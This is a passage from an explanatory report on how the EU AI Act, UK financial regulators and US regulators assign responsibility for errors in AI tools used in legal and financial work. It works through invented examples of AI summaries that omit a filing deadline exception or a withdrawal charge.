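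- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or reliability. The provider decides whether the exception applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus still requires registration but shortened the form.

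Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, similarly excludes purely administrative court work from the high-risk category if it does not affect the outcome of individual cases. Removing names from judgments is one example.

### One summarising tool in four settings

The same foundation model, prone to the same errors, can be inside or outside the high-risk list depending on the product's intended users and purpose.

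| Setting | What the tool does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | Summarises a rule for advice or a court document | No | Lawyers act for their clients, not for the court |
| Judge's chambers | Finds and summarises the law that bears on a pending case | Probably yes | Point 8(a) |
| Bank's compliance desk | Summarises a regulator's filing rule | No | No entry in Annex III covers it |
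| Credit decision about a person | Summarises an applicant's finances and rates their ability to repay | Yes | Point 5(b) |

**The law firm** is the clearest case, because the European Commission states in the draft that tools for parties and their lawyers are outside point 8(a), even if the lawyers use them to prepare documents for a court. A lawyer's false citation can still mislead a judge, as in *Shahid v. Esaam*, but this does not change the tool's classification.

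The integrator's sales material could make a product high-risk. If a company advertises one legal product to "law firms and courts", the product's intended purpose includes helping judges, which is a high-risk use. The draft applies this reasoning to credit tools with mixed uses. A law firm that buys the legal product would apparently become the deployer of a high-risk system, although the firm's own work is not on the list of high-risk uses. The integrator could avoid this by selling courts a separate version.

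In a judge's chambers, whether an AI tool is high-risk depends on the kind of summary it produces. The European Commission does not regard a tool that merely retrieves cases by keyword as high-risk. A tool that identifies and summarises the relevant legal issues, or suggests precedents after analysing the facts of the case, is probably high-risk. However, the Commission gives the example of a public case-law database that summarises published decisions and search results, which it treats as exempt because the task is narrow and procedural. A court press officer could also use AI to summarise a judgment for the public without making the tool high-risk.

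The Commission's distinction between general summaries of precedent and summaries written for a particular case makes more sense as a measure of how close the software comes to doing the judge's own reasoning. It is hard to defend on accuracy alone, because a general summary can leave out an exception just as easily, and the judge may rely on it just as much.

A judge's clerk might use an ordinary chatbot, as one in Mississippi did with Perplexity. If the chatbot's provider had consistently excluded legal analysis for courts, a European court that adopted it for that work could itself become a provider under Article 25, because it would have changed the chatbot's intended purpose. It's unclear whether one clerk's use would be enough to make the court a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

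The bank's compliance desk uses the tool to meet the bank's own legal obligations. The draft gives a similar example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so the system does not count as a law enforcement tool. Summarising a filing rule is even further from the uses listed in Annex III.

If a tool used in a credit decision only summarises the applicable lending rules for a loan officer, it is probably preparing for the assessment, and Article 6(3) could exempt it from high-risk classification. If it concludes from bank statements that the applicant is likely to miss payments, it is evaluating the person's finances, and no exception is available. A tool that picks out "important" transactions without giving a rating is harder to classify, but it would probably be high-risk too, because the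 draft treats sorting information into useful and less useful as a value judgement.

Point 5(b) covers loans to people but not to companies, even if the bank checks the owner who guarantees the loan. The Commission also excludes credit it considers inessential, such as travel loans and premium credit cards, and tools whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. A separate entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims handling.

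### What changes when a system is high-risk

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this. For the uses discussed here, the provider carries out the official assessment without an outside inspector.

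Courts and lenders would therefore receive accuracy figures that law firms have no right to receive. The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider. This reporting duty could help companies further up the chain learn of errors that they would otherwise hear about only through contracts or goodwill.

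A bank that uses AI to assess a loan applicant must also tell the applicant that it is doing so. Before first using the system, the bank must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Anyone who suffers a significant adverse effect from the decision can demand an explanation of the AI's part in it.

### What remains for ordinary legal work

Two articles of the Act still apply directly to the law firm and the compliance desk. Article 4 concerns "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough of it. The amended version requires them to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, and expressly does not require them to guarantee any individual's level.

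EU legislators said businesses had found that the old duty did not suit every type of organisation and was a burden on small ones in particular. The change makes little difference to a European law firm whose professional body already requires competence, but it matters more for a compliance desk whose staff have no professional licence.

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission issued guidelines on these duties in July 2026.

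A private memo to a client is not a publication, so Article 50 does not require the firm to label it. A public briefing on the firm's website could need a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption applies even if the review is poor, so a partner who skims the briefing and misses the 60-day error still removes the need for a label.

If the law firm and the bank in the late-filing example were both in the EU, no provision of the Act would require the model provider, the integrator or the firm to check the deadline. The provider could supply every Annex XII document, the integrator could mark its output and the firm could train its staff, and the summary could still give the deadline as 60 days instead of 30.

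### Dates, supervisors and fines

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, including Articles 25 and 26, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy (in its amended form since July 2026) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50, and the Commission's powers to fine model providers |
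| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The standards are still late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management. Model providers have a code of practice instead, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

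A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by August 2030 in any case. Integrators often replace the foundation model inside a product. This should probably count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not settle the question.

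The Commission alone enforces the rules on models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Integrators can complain to the AI Office if a model provider breaks the rules, for example by withholding the Annex XII documents.

National authorities supervise most products. The same maximum fines apply to breaches of Article 50, of a deployer's duties under Article 26 and, since the Omnibus, of the duties to cooperate and make written agreements under Article 25. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two limits, so a legal start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

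The AI Office supervises a product in place of the national authorities when the same company, or group of companies, develops both the product and its model. It could therefore supervise a CoCounsel Legal function that runs on Thomson Reuters' own model, if that model counts as general-purpose. National authorities would still supervise the functions that run on Claude. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Under the Omnibus, national authorities remain responsible for tools for courts and certain systems from financial institutions.

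None of this money goes to the person harmed. Fines that the AI Office imposes on product companies go into the EU's general budget. The bank that filed late could complain to a national authority, which might investigate. But to recover its $500,000, the bank would have to use other law, such as national rules on contracts and negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is also separate from the Act. A breach of the Act might still help a claimant show that a company was careless.

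### Objections to the division between providers and deployers

Some lawyers for technology companies think the draft guidance places too heavy a burden on providers. Under the draft, the Commission would treat a broadly marketed AI system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its contracts, advertising and technical documents. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. DLA Piper (2026), an international law firm, warns that this requirement "may set a high bar" for companies that promote one product for recruitment, legal research and public decision-making.

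In its draft, the Commission answers that a company should not advertise a use and then disclaim it in the small print. The worry also seems overstated for legal research, because the draft leaves lawyers' tools off the high-risk list. A provider has to be careful about use by courts, but it can keep selling to law firms.

The opposite objection is that the list leaves out too much. The $500,000 summary brings almost no duties, while a tool that drafts a decision in a small claims case brings all of them. This is partly because legislators meant the list to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not a bank's money. Professional rules also protect clients, but they bind the lawyer and can't make an integrator measure its errors or tell the lawyer about them.

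The division of duties also depends on each party knowing enough to do its share, yet nobody in the chain sees the whole system. Many organisations hold several roles at once, but the Act covers this because a company that is both provider and deployer has both sets of duties. Under the draft guidance, connected AI components also count as one system if their combined output influences a decision, so a company can't avoid the high-risk duties by splitting its product into parts that look harmless.

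The harder problem is that companies may not know how the AI products they buy can fail. The Omnibus helped by making clear that an original provider must disclose known failures to a company that turns its product into a high-risk system. A law firm that buys a research tool for its intended purpose has no equivalent right to this information, so it has to ask for it in its contract.

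## Who answers inside a financial firm for what its AI says?

The EU AI Act places almost no duties on a bank that uses AI to read its financial regulator's rules. But the regulator still expects the bank to comply with all of them, even if a clerk, consultant or foundation model misreads one. Britain also holds named executives responsible for their own parts of the business. The United States relies mainly on each firm's duty to supervise its staff.

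### Named people under the UK rules

Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to penalise the executives of failed banks. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

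A senior manager holds a job on the regulators' list of "senior management functions", such as chief executive, finance chief or head of compliance. A regulator must approve them before they start, and the firm files a statement of each manager's responsibilities. According to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, extra requirements apply to firms that both regulators supervise and to a group of larger firms called "enhanced".

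The firm itself must certify that certain other employees, such as investment advisers, are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules bind most of the remaining staff too. One rule requires due skill, care and diligence, so an analyst who passes on an AI summary without reading the source could personally breach it.

No function on the list is specific to AI, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA and PRA told a parliamentary inquiry they saw no need for one. The law firm expects attention at many firms to fall on the chief operations function, known as SMF24, because its holder normally runs the technology. That makes more sense for a system failure than for a wrong summary of a rule, because the operations chief may not know what the rule means, while the manager whose team relied on the summary should.

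### What "reasonable steps" means

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a senior manager is not automatically liable when the firm breaks a rule. The regulator must prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for managing the activity in which this happened; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

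Parliament first passed a law requiring managers to prove that they took reasonable steps, but reversed this in 2016. Under its guidance, the FCA considers what the manager knew or should have known at the time. Managers may delegate, but they must choose a suitable person and oversee the work effectively. American courts and the Solicitors Regulation Authority take much the same view of lawyers.

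The closest precedent involves ordinary software. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's written assurance that it was ready, without questioning that assurance enough. A manager who relied on an integrator's promise of "hallucination-free" citations would be in a similar position.

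Generative AI makes it harder to know how much oversight is enough. City AM's *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* points out that the output varies with each interaction and that no human can check it as fast as the system produces it. Suppose a bank's tool writes 200,000 summaries for customers in a year and 0.5% of them leave out an important charge. If staff check 300 at random during the year, they have about a 22% chance of finding none of the 1,000 misleading summaries. If they check 300 a month, they should find about 18. A manager who chose the smaller sample could show the regulator a clean report, but would struggle to defend the choice if anyone had calculated these odds beforehand.

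### When a customer gets a misleading summary

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It applies to dealings with consumers and some small businesses, so it would not help the bank in the late-filing example. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also give customers information they can understand and use to make decisions, and test important communications where appropriate.

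Suppose a savings app uses a foundation model to summarise the terms of a fixed-rate account paying 4%. The full terms include a charge of 180 days' interest for early withdrawal, but the summary omits it. A customer deposits £20,000 and takes it out after four months. She has earned about £267 and pays a charge of about £395, so she gets back nearly £130 less than she put in.

The firm would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, given the measured error rates of legal tools. A link to the full terms might help its case, but the firm offered the summary so that customers would not have to read them.

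The Consumer Duty does not require every sentence to be correct. The FCA judges a firm by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm in the same business, so a rare error in a well-tested tool might not breach the Duty. The FCA's older requirement that communications be fair, clear and not misleading applies more directly to a single bad summary.

When a firm finds that it has caused foreseeable harm, it must put things right for the customers affected, so it has to know who they are. An error in a printed leaflet is the same for every customer, but a model may write a different summary for each one. A firm that hasn't kept the outputs therefore can't tell which customers received faulty summaries.

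A customer cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but she can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. Addleshaw Goddard notes that where the Duty applies, senior managers and other staff must personally act to deliver good outcomes. An executive who learned of the omission and left the tool running could breach that rule, even if someone else had approved the tool.

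### The Treasury Committee's demand

The FCA has long held that these rules are enough. In late 2025 it gave evidence to an inquiry by the House of Commons Treasury Committee. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) describes that evidence as showing a balance between promoting innovation and protecting consumers. But in its January 2026 report, the Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm.

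It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance senior managers need in order to answer for harm that AI causes. It did not ask for a British version of the EU AI Act. Lawyers shared the concern about senior managers. In *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, Davidson (2026) reported on 28 January that the FCA faced calls to close gaps that could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failings.

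The FCA kept to its position. The trade publication FOW (2026) reported that Alex Smith, the regulator's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, promised in June that a paper on good and poor practice would follow later in the year. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the FCA's approach is to manage AI risks through existing frameworks, including the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime.

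### The Mills Review and the person who only watches

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to look further ahead. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, examined how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and made seven priority recommendations. In *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), the FCA says it expects that firms and consumers will let AI recommend actions, start transactions and carry out decisions "within agreed parameters".

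Mills described growing AI autonomy through five roles a person can have in relation to the system. Manchanda and Lovegrove, in *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, relate these roles to the Consumer Duty. The right-hand column below applies each role to reading a new rule.

| Human role | Who leads the work | Reading a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person, using AI as a tool | An analyst reads the rule and asks AI to explain one paragraph |
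| Collaborator | The person and the AI together | They draft the summary in turns |
| Consultant | The AI, asking the person for input | The AI drafts it and asks whether the bank has foreign branches |
| Approver | The AI, until it needs permission | The analyst approves the finished summary |
| Observer | The AI | The AI updates the bank's filing calendar, and the analyst can stop it |

An operator who reads the rule has a good chance of noticing a missing exception. An approver sees a tidy summary in which nothing looks missing, and an observer may see only a date in a calendar. The senior manager has the same legal responsibility in every row, but from operator to observer there is less and less evidence that somebody exercised judgement.

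If a manager tested the system, limited what it could do and monitored it, and it still harmed customers, the regulator might be unable to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Nobody would then be personally liable, though the firm still would be. Managers, meanwhile, fear that the regulator will decide afterwards that they should have done more. Both problems come from uncertainty about what counts as reasonable steps, so clearer guidance would help.

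CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that Mills considered the existing framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI gains autonomy. A&O Shearman's lawyers, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the senior managers' regime and the Consumer Duty to stay unchanged, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) advises firms to map their "autonomy footprint", which in practice means finding out where staff have already become approvers or observers.

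### Does the FCA's October paper answer the Committee?

On 19 October the FCA published the promised paper, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). Its examples of good and poor practice come from supervision, talks with industry and the FCA's own testing programmes for AI. The paper covers three areas, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026):

- **The Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers**, such as people who are ill or in financial difficulty
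- **Governance and accountability**, including who in the firm is responsible for an AI system
- **Operational resilience**, or whether the firm can keep its important services running when something fails

The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Latham's lawyers advised firms to compare each AI use with the examples and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, similarly concluded in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that firms need different controls for different uses. For example, a firm should not use the same approval form for a tool that tidies meeting notes and one that tells customers about withdrawal charges.

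The paper appeared ten weeks before the Committee's deadline and covers both of the Committee's subjects, but it may not be the "comprehensive, practical guidance" the Committee wanted. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The paper's format supports his criticism. Its examples of good and poor practice describe what careful and careless firms did, so a senior manager whose firm falls between the two still has to guess what the regulator expects.

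More precise guidance would also have a drawback. If the FCA announced that checking 300 summaries a month was enough, many firms would check exactly 300, including those whose tools needed far more checking. The FCA could avoid this by working through a few cases in full, each with a named manager, a failure and a decision about whether the manager's steps were reasonable. That would be closer to what the Committee asked for than a fixed number or a list of good habits.

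### The November statement on agents

The FCA added to its expectations on 24 November in the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Its main concern is AI that moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm must be able to show that it understands:

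- how much autonomy the system has
- what risks it creates
- what controls those risks need, both in real time and under stress

This came six days after Rundle's comments. It is more useful to a senior manager than a general reminder of accountability, because each item can go into a document that the manager signs, but it does not settle how much testing or human review is enough.

Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A bank must work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and who bears the loss if the bank accepts a payment instruction the customer did not want. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's worry that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", a problem that matters most when consumers use chatbots directly. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control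 is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported on 30 November that the FCA wanted clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

### The American approach

Most US brokerage firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules under the oversight of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024), FINRA reminded firms that its existing rules apply whatever technology they use, including generative AI tools they build or buy. The notice created no new duties.

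Rule 3110 requires firms to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, with written procedures and named supervisors. If a firm uses AI within that system, for example to review employees' emails, FINRA expects the procedures to cover the model's accuracy and reliability. Under a related rule, the chief executive must certify each year that the firm has processes for maintaining and testing its compliance policies. This certification names one executive for the whole system, whereas the British statements of responsibility name someone for each part of the business.

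**Communications.** Rule 2210 bars false or misleading statements to the public. It also bars firms from omitting a material fact or qualification if the omission would make the communication misleading, which is almost exactly what happened in the savings summary. A qualified supervisor must generally approve a communication before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. FINRA has confirmed that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI wrote them.

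Advance approval works for a newsletter but works badly for a chatbot that writes a new answer for every customer. The firm has to treat these answers more like employees' correspondence, which it can supervise through sampling and later review.

SEC rules require brokerage firms to keep communications about their business, including internal memos, generally for at least three years. This covers memos that contain AI summaries. It is less clear whether firms must also keep an analyst's exchange with the AI tool, since it may never have gone to another person.

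FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, found that firms most often used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information. It warned that models can misstate rules, regulations or policies, and suggested that firms log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the output. These suggestions are not separate rules, but a firm that ignored them would find it harder to defend its supervision as reasonable.

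The SEC has likewise relied on existing law. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would not have set an accuracy standard for summaries. Investment advisers already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first, and they must have written compliance policies and a chief compliance officer.

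The SEC can also act against an individual who failed reasonably to supervise someone who broke securities law. The supervisor has a defence if the firm had sound procedures and the supervisor followed them without reason to suspect a violation. The rule resembles Britain's reasonable steps standard, but it applies only when another person under the supervisor's control has committed a violation. Because an AI tool isn't a person, the SEC would probably have to build its case on a violation by the employee who used it.

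### An exception goes missing inside a bank

In an invented example, a British bank's compliance team asks an AI tool to summarise a new filing rule. The rule gives most banks 30 days to file, but only 10 to those with foreign branches. The summary leaves out this exception, which applies to the bank because it has a branch in Dublin. An analyst copies the summary into a memo, the finance team changes its calendar to match, and the bank files on day 24, two weeks late.

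The bank has broken the rule. The harder question is which people inside it failed. The FCA's Handbook has general rules on organisation, risk control and outsourcing, which Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* lists, but these do not prescribe a procedure for AI summaries. A sensible bank could meet them like this:

| Step | Who does it | What the bank should have on file |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool for reading rules | Operations chief and head of compliance | Permitted uses, model version, and tests on rules whose exceptions staff already knew |
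| Check the summary | Compliance analyst | The full rule, the prompt, the output and the analyst's corrections |
| Apply the rule to this bank | A second compliance officer | A note of the Dublin branch and the deadline that follows from it |
| Change the calendar | The manager in charge of filings | The date, the approver's name and the paragraph relied on |
| Monitor the process | Head of compliance | Samples checked, errors found and changes made |

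The third step is the most likely to be missing, because an analyst can check the summary against the rule without knowing about the Dublin branch. Approving the tool also involves checking its supplier and testing the model, both of which have their own rules.

If the head of compliance had required analysts to read the original text of every deadline, trained them and checked samples of their work, the regulator would probably struggle to prove a failure to take reasonable steps. An analyst who skipped the reading could still have breached the duty of skill and care. If the head of compliance had instead bought the tool to halve the team and told the remaining analysts to trust it, the head of compliance would be mostly at fault.

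The finance chief could also be held responsible, because the breach was in the bank's filings, not in the compliance team's memo. Executives have to rely on specialist colleagues, so trusting a memo from compliance would usually be reasonable, but less so if the finance chief knew that nobody had read the rule. In the late-filing example, the bank had advice from an outside law firm, which gives its executives a better defence than a summary their own staff generated.

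An American brokerage firm with the same missing exception would face similar questions about its procedures, supervisors and records. The communications rule would matter only if the summary was sent outside the firm. FINRA would first examine whether the firm's supervisory system was reasonable, while the British regulators could also start with the statement of responsibilities and ask the manager named in it what they did.

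### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no published case of a British or American financial regulator penalising a firm or an executive for something generative AI wrote. FD Capital's guide *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, which predates the October paper, also describes no enforcement precedent for a senior manager's oversight of AI. Regulators often deal with problems privately through supervision, so firms may have made such mistakes without a published penalty.

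The SEC's best-known AI cases concern what firms claimed about their technology. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges of making false or misleading statements about their use of AI. The people who wrote the marketing were at fault, and the accuracy of any model's output was not at issue.

That may change soon in Britain. Lawyers expect the FCA to use supervision and enforcement to address AI failings it has detected at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. A first case against a senior manager would probably clarify what "reasonable steps" requires more than another set of examples would, but that manager would have had to choose those steps before the requirement was clear.

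## How do financial regulators deal with a model supplier they do not supervise?

A bank is responsible to its regulator for errors that may start at companies the regulator does not supervise. A model provider needs no financial licence to sell a foundation model to a bank, or to an integrator that sells to banks. The bank usually can't inspect the model or its training data, and the supplier may replace the model without telling the bank. Liu and colleagues found that a newer ChatGPT model invented citations more often than an older one, so a tool that passed a bank's tests one year could be worse the next.

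Financial regulators mostly work through the firms they supervise. They expect a firm to test the models it relies on (model risk management) and to check its suppliers before and while using them (third-party risk management). In the UK and the EU, regulators can also oversee a few critical suppliers directly.

### What validating a model involves

Banks relied on mathematical models long before language models existed, for example to estimate how many borrowers would default. Validation means checking whether such a model performs as expected and where it fails, usually before anyone uses it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides the work into three parts:

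- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the developer's own tests.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare the model's outputs with what really happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they keep checking as products, customers and markets change.

The reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

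A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with actual defaults a year later. When an AI tool summarises a filing rule, the bank has no such outcome to check the summary against unless it misses the deadline. Its staff therefore have to read a set of rules and compare them with the summaries. Conceptual soundness is even harder to assess, because nobody can tell from a foundation model's billions of parameters whether it will leave out an exception. The Federal Reserve accepts that comparing a model with other models may be more practical than evaluating its theory.

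The bank also needs enough test questions to notice when a supplier changes the model. Suppose the old version got 2% of summaries wrong and the new one gets 6% wrong. On a set of 50 rules, the old version would make one mistake on average, and the new one would have about a 19% chance of making one or none. On 200 rules, the old version would average four mistakes, and the new one would have less than a 1% chance of making four or fewer.

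### The American guidance that leaves out generative AI

The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued revised guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The guidance, known as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13, replaced a 2011 version. According to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, regulators told banks in the 2011 version to review each model at least once a year, get evidence from vendors of how they developed their models, and plan for a vendor's failure.

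The new version has no yearly schedule and does not explicitly call for such plans. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They still want banks to understand a vendor's model and monitor its results, but they accept that the vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret.

The regulators also left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes these technologies as "novel and rapidly evolving". An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers now have to sort out many AI problems themselves. This objection has some force because a bank could once cite the 2011 guidance when it asked a vendor for evidence. But the old guidance already fitted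 poorly with a tool that summarises rules, because it defined a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates". The new definition keeps that phrase, so a tool that writes text might fall outside it even without the exclusion.

Despite the exclusion, a footnote tells banks to choose suitable controls for generative AI through their ordinary risk management. Another footnote warns that regulators may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

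In April the regulators promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on banks' use of AI. They do not seem to have issued it. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request through 2 December.

The OCC instead published a framework for its own examiners in November, which calls AI "super intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests basing the strength of controls more on the harm an AI failure would do than on the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. That is sensible for payments, but a summary of a filing rule is also internal drafting, and relying on one cost $500,000 in the late-filing example. To recognize that risk, an examiner would have to find out that someone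 copies the summary into the filing calendar.

The OCC's framework shows what examiners may ask banks about, including testing and vendors, but it is not a standard and creates no new expectations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework suggests that banks could adapt some principles of model risk management to models that come from third parties or change continuously.

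*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers. American banks therefore have to answer examiners' questions about generative AI without a settled standard for a good answer.

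### Britain's wider definition

In the UK, the PRA has applied its own principles, SS1/23, since May 2024. They cover models with qualitative as well as numerical output, so a tool that summarises rules can count as a model.

| | US guidance, 2026 | UK principles, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Output that counts | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Generative AI | Out of scope | No exclusion |
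| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital |
| Vendor's model | Understand it and monitor its results | Be satisfied that its validation meets the bank's own standards, and validate the bank's use of it |
| Person in charge | Clear roles, no particular post | A named senior manager |

A bank may not be able to meet the PRA's stricter expectations, because it can't be sure that a model provider's validation meets the bank's standards unless the provider shows how it tested the model. Those tests are also unlikely to cover British regulators' filing rules. The bank can validate its own use of the model without the provider's help, and this is probably the more useful check against wrong summaries. The PRA's SS1/23 doesn't apply to many smaller British banks or to any financial advisers.

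### Checking the supplier

Even if a model passes every test, its supplier may lose the bank's data, go out of business or withdraw the product. Third-party risk management deals with these dangers. The EU has the most detailed rules, in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies. DORA covers digital services that a firm receives on an ongoing basis, which would normally include a subscription to an AI tool. A financial firm that uses a supplier remains fully responsible for following the law.

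DORA's strictest contract terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important function".

| Check | What DORA requires for such a function | What it could mean for a tool that summarises rules |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | The firm assesses the supplier and the risks before signing | Find out whose model is inside, where the data goes and how the tool performs on known rules |
| Audit rights | The firm and its regulator get "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" | Inspect security, records and test results |
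| Notice of changes | The supplier reports developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels | Hear about a new model, if the service levels include accuracy |
| Exit plan | The firm can leave without disrupting its business, with a transition period | Keep a second tool, or staff who can read the rules |

The notice requirement can miss a change of AI model, because service levels usually measure things like availability and response time. An integrator that replaces the model can still meet those targets even if the tool's summaries become less accurate. A bank that wants notice of a new model should require it in the contract, or agree on an accuracy target that a new model might cause the integrator to miss.

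It is also debatable whether reading filing rules is a critical or important function. DORA's definition includes work whose "defective" performance would materially impair the firm's continuing compliance with financial law. One late filing might not do that, but errors in a tool that sets every deadline in the bank's calendar could.

American guidance from 2023 covers much the same ground but is not binding. It follows a supplier relationship from planning and due diligence through contract negotiation and monitoring to termination. In September 2026 the three bank regulators and the credit union regulator proposed replacing it with shorter guidance. They have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in place until they finish.

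The proposal would leave more to each bank's judgement. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that the proposal omits the lists of things to consider when negotiating a contract or monitoring a supplier. If a young technology company does not allow site visits or share everything a bank requests, the bank could decide that other factors make up for this. The bank would still be liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities.

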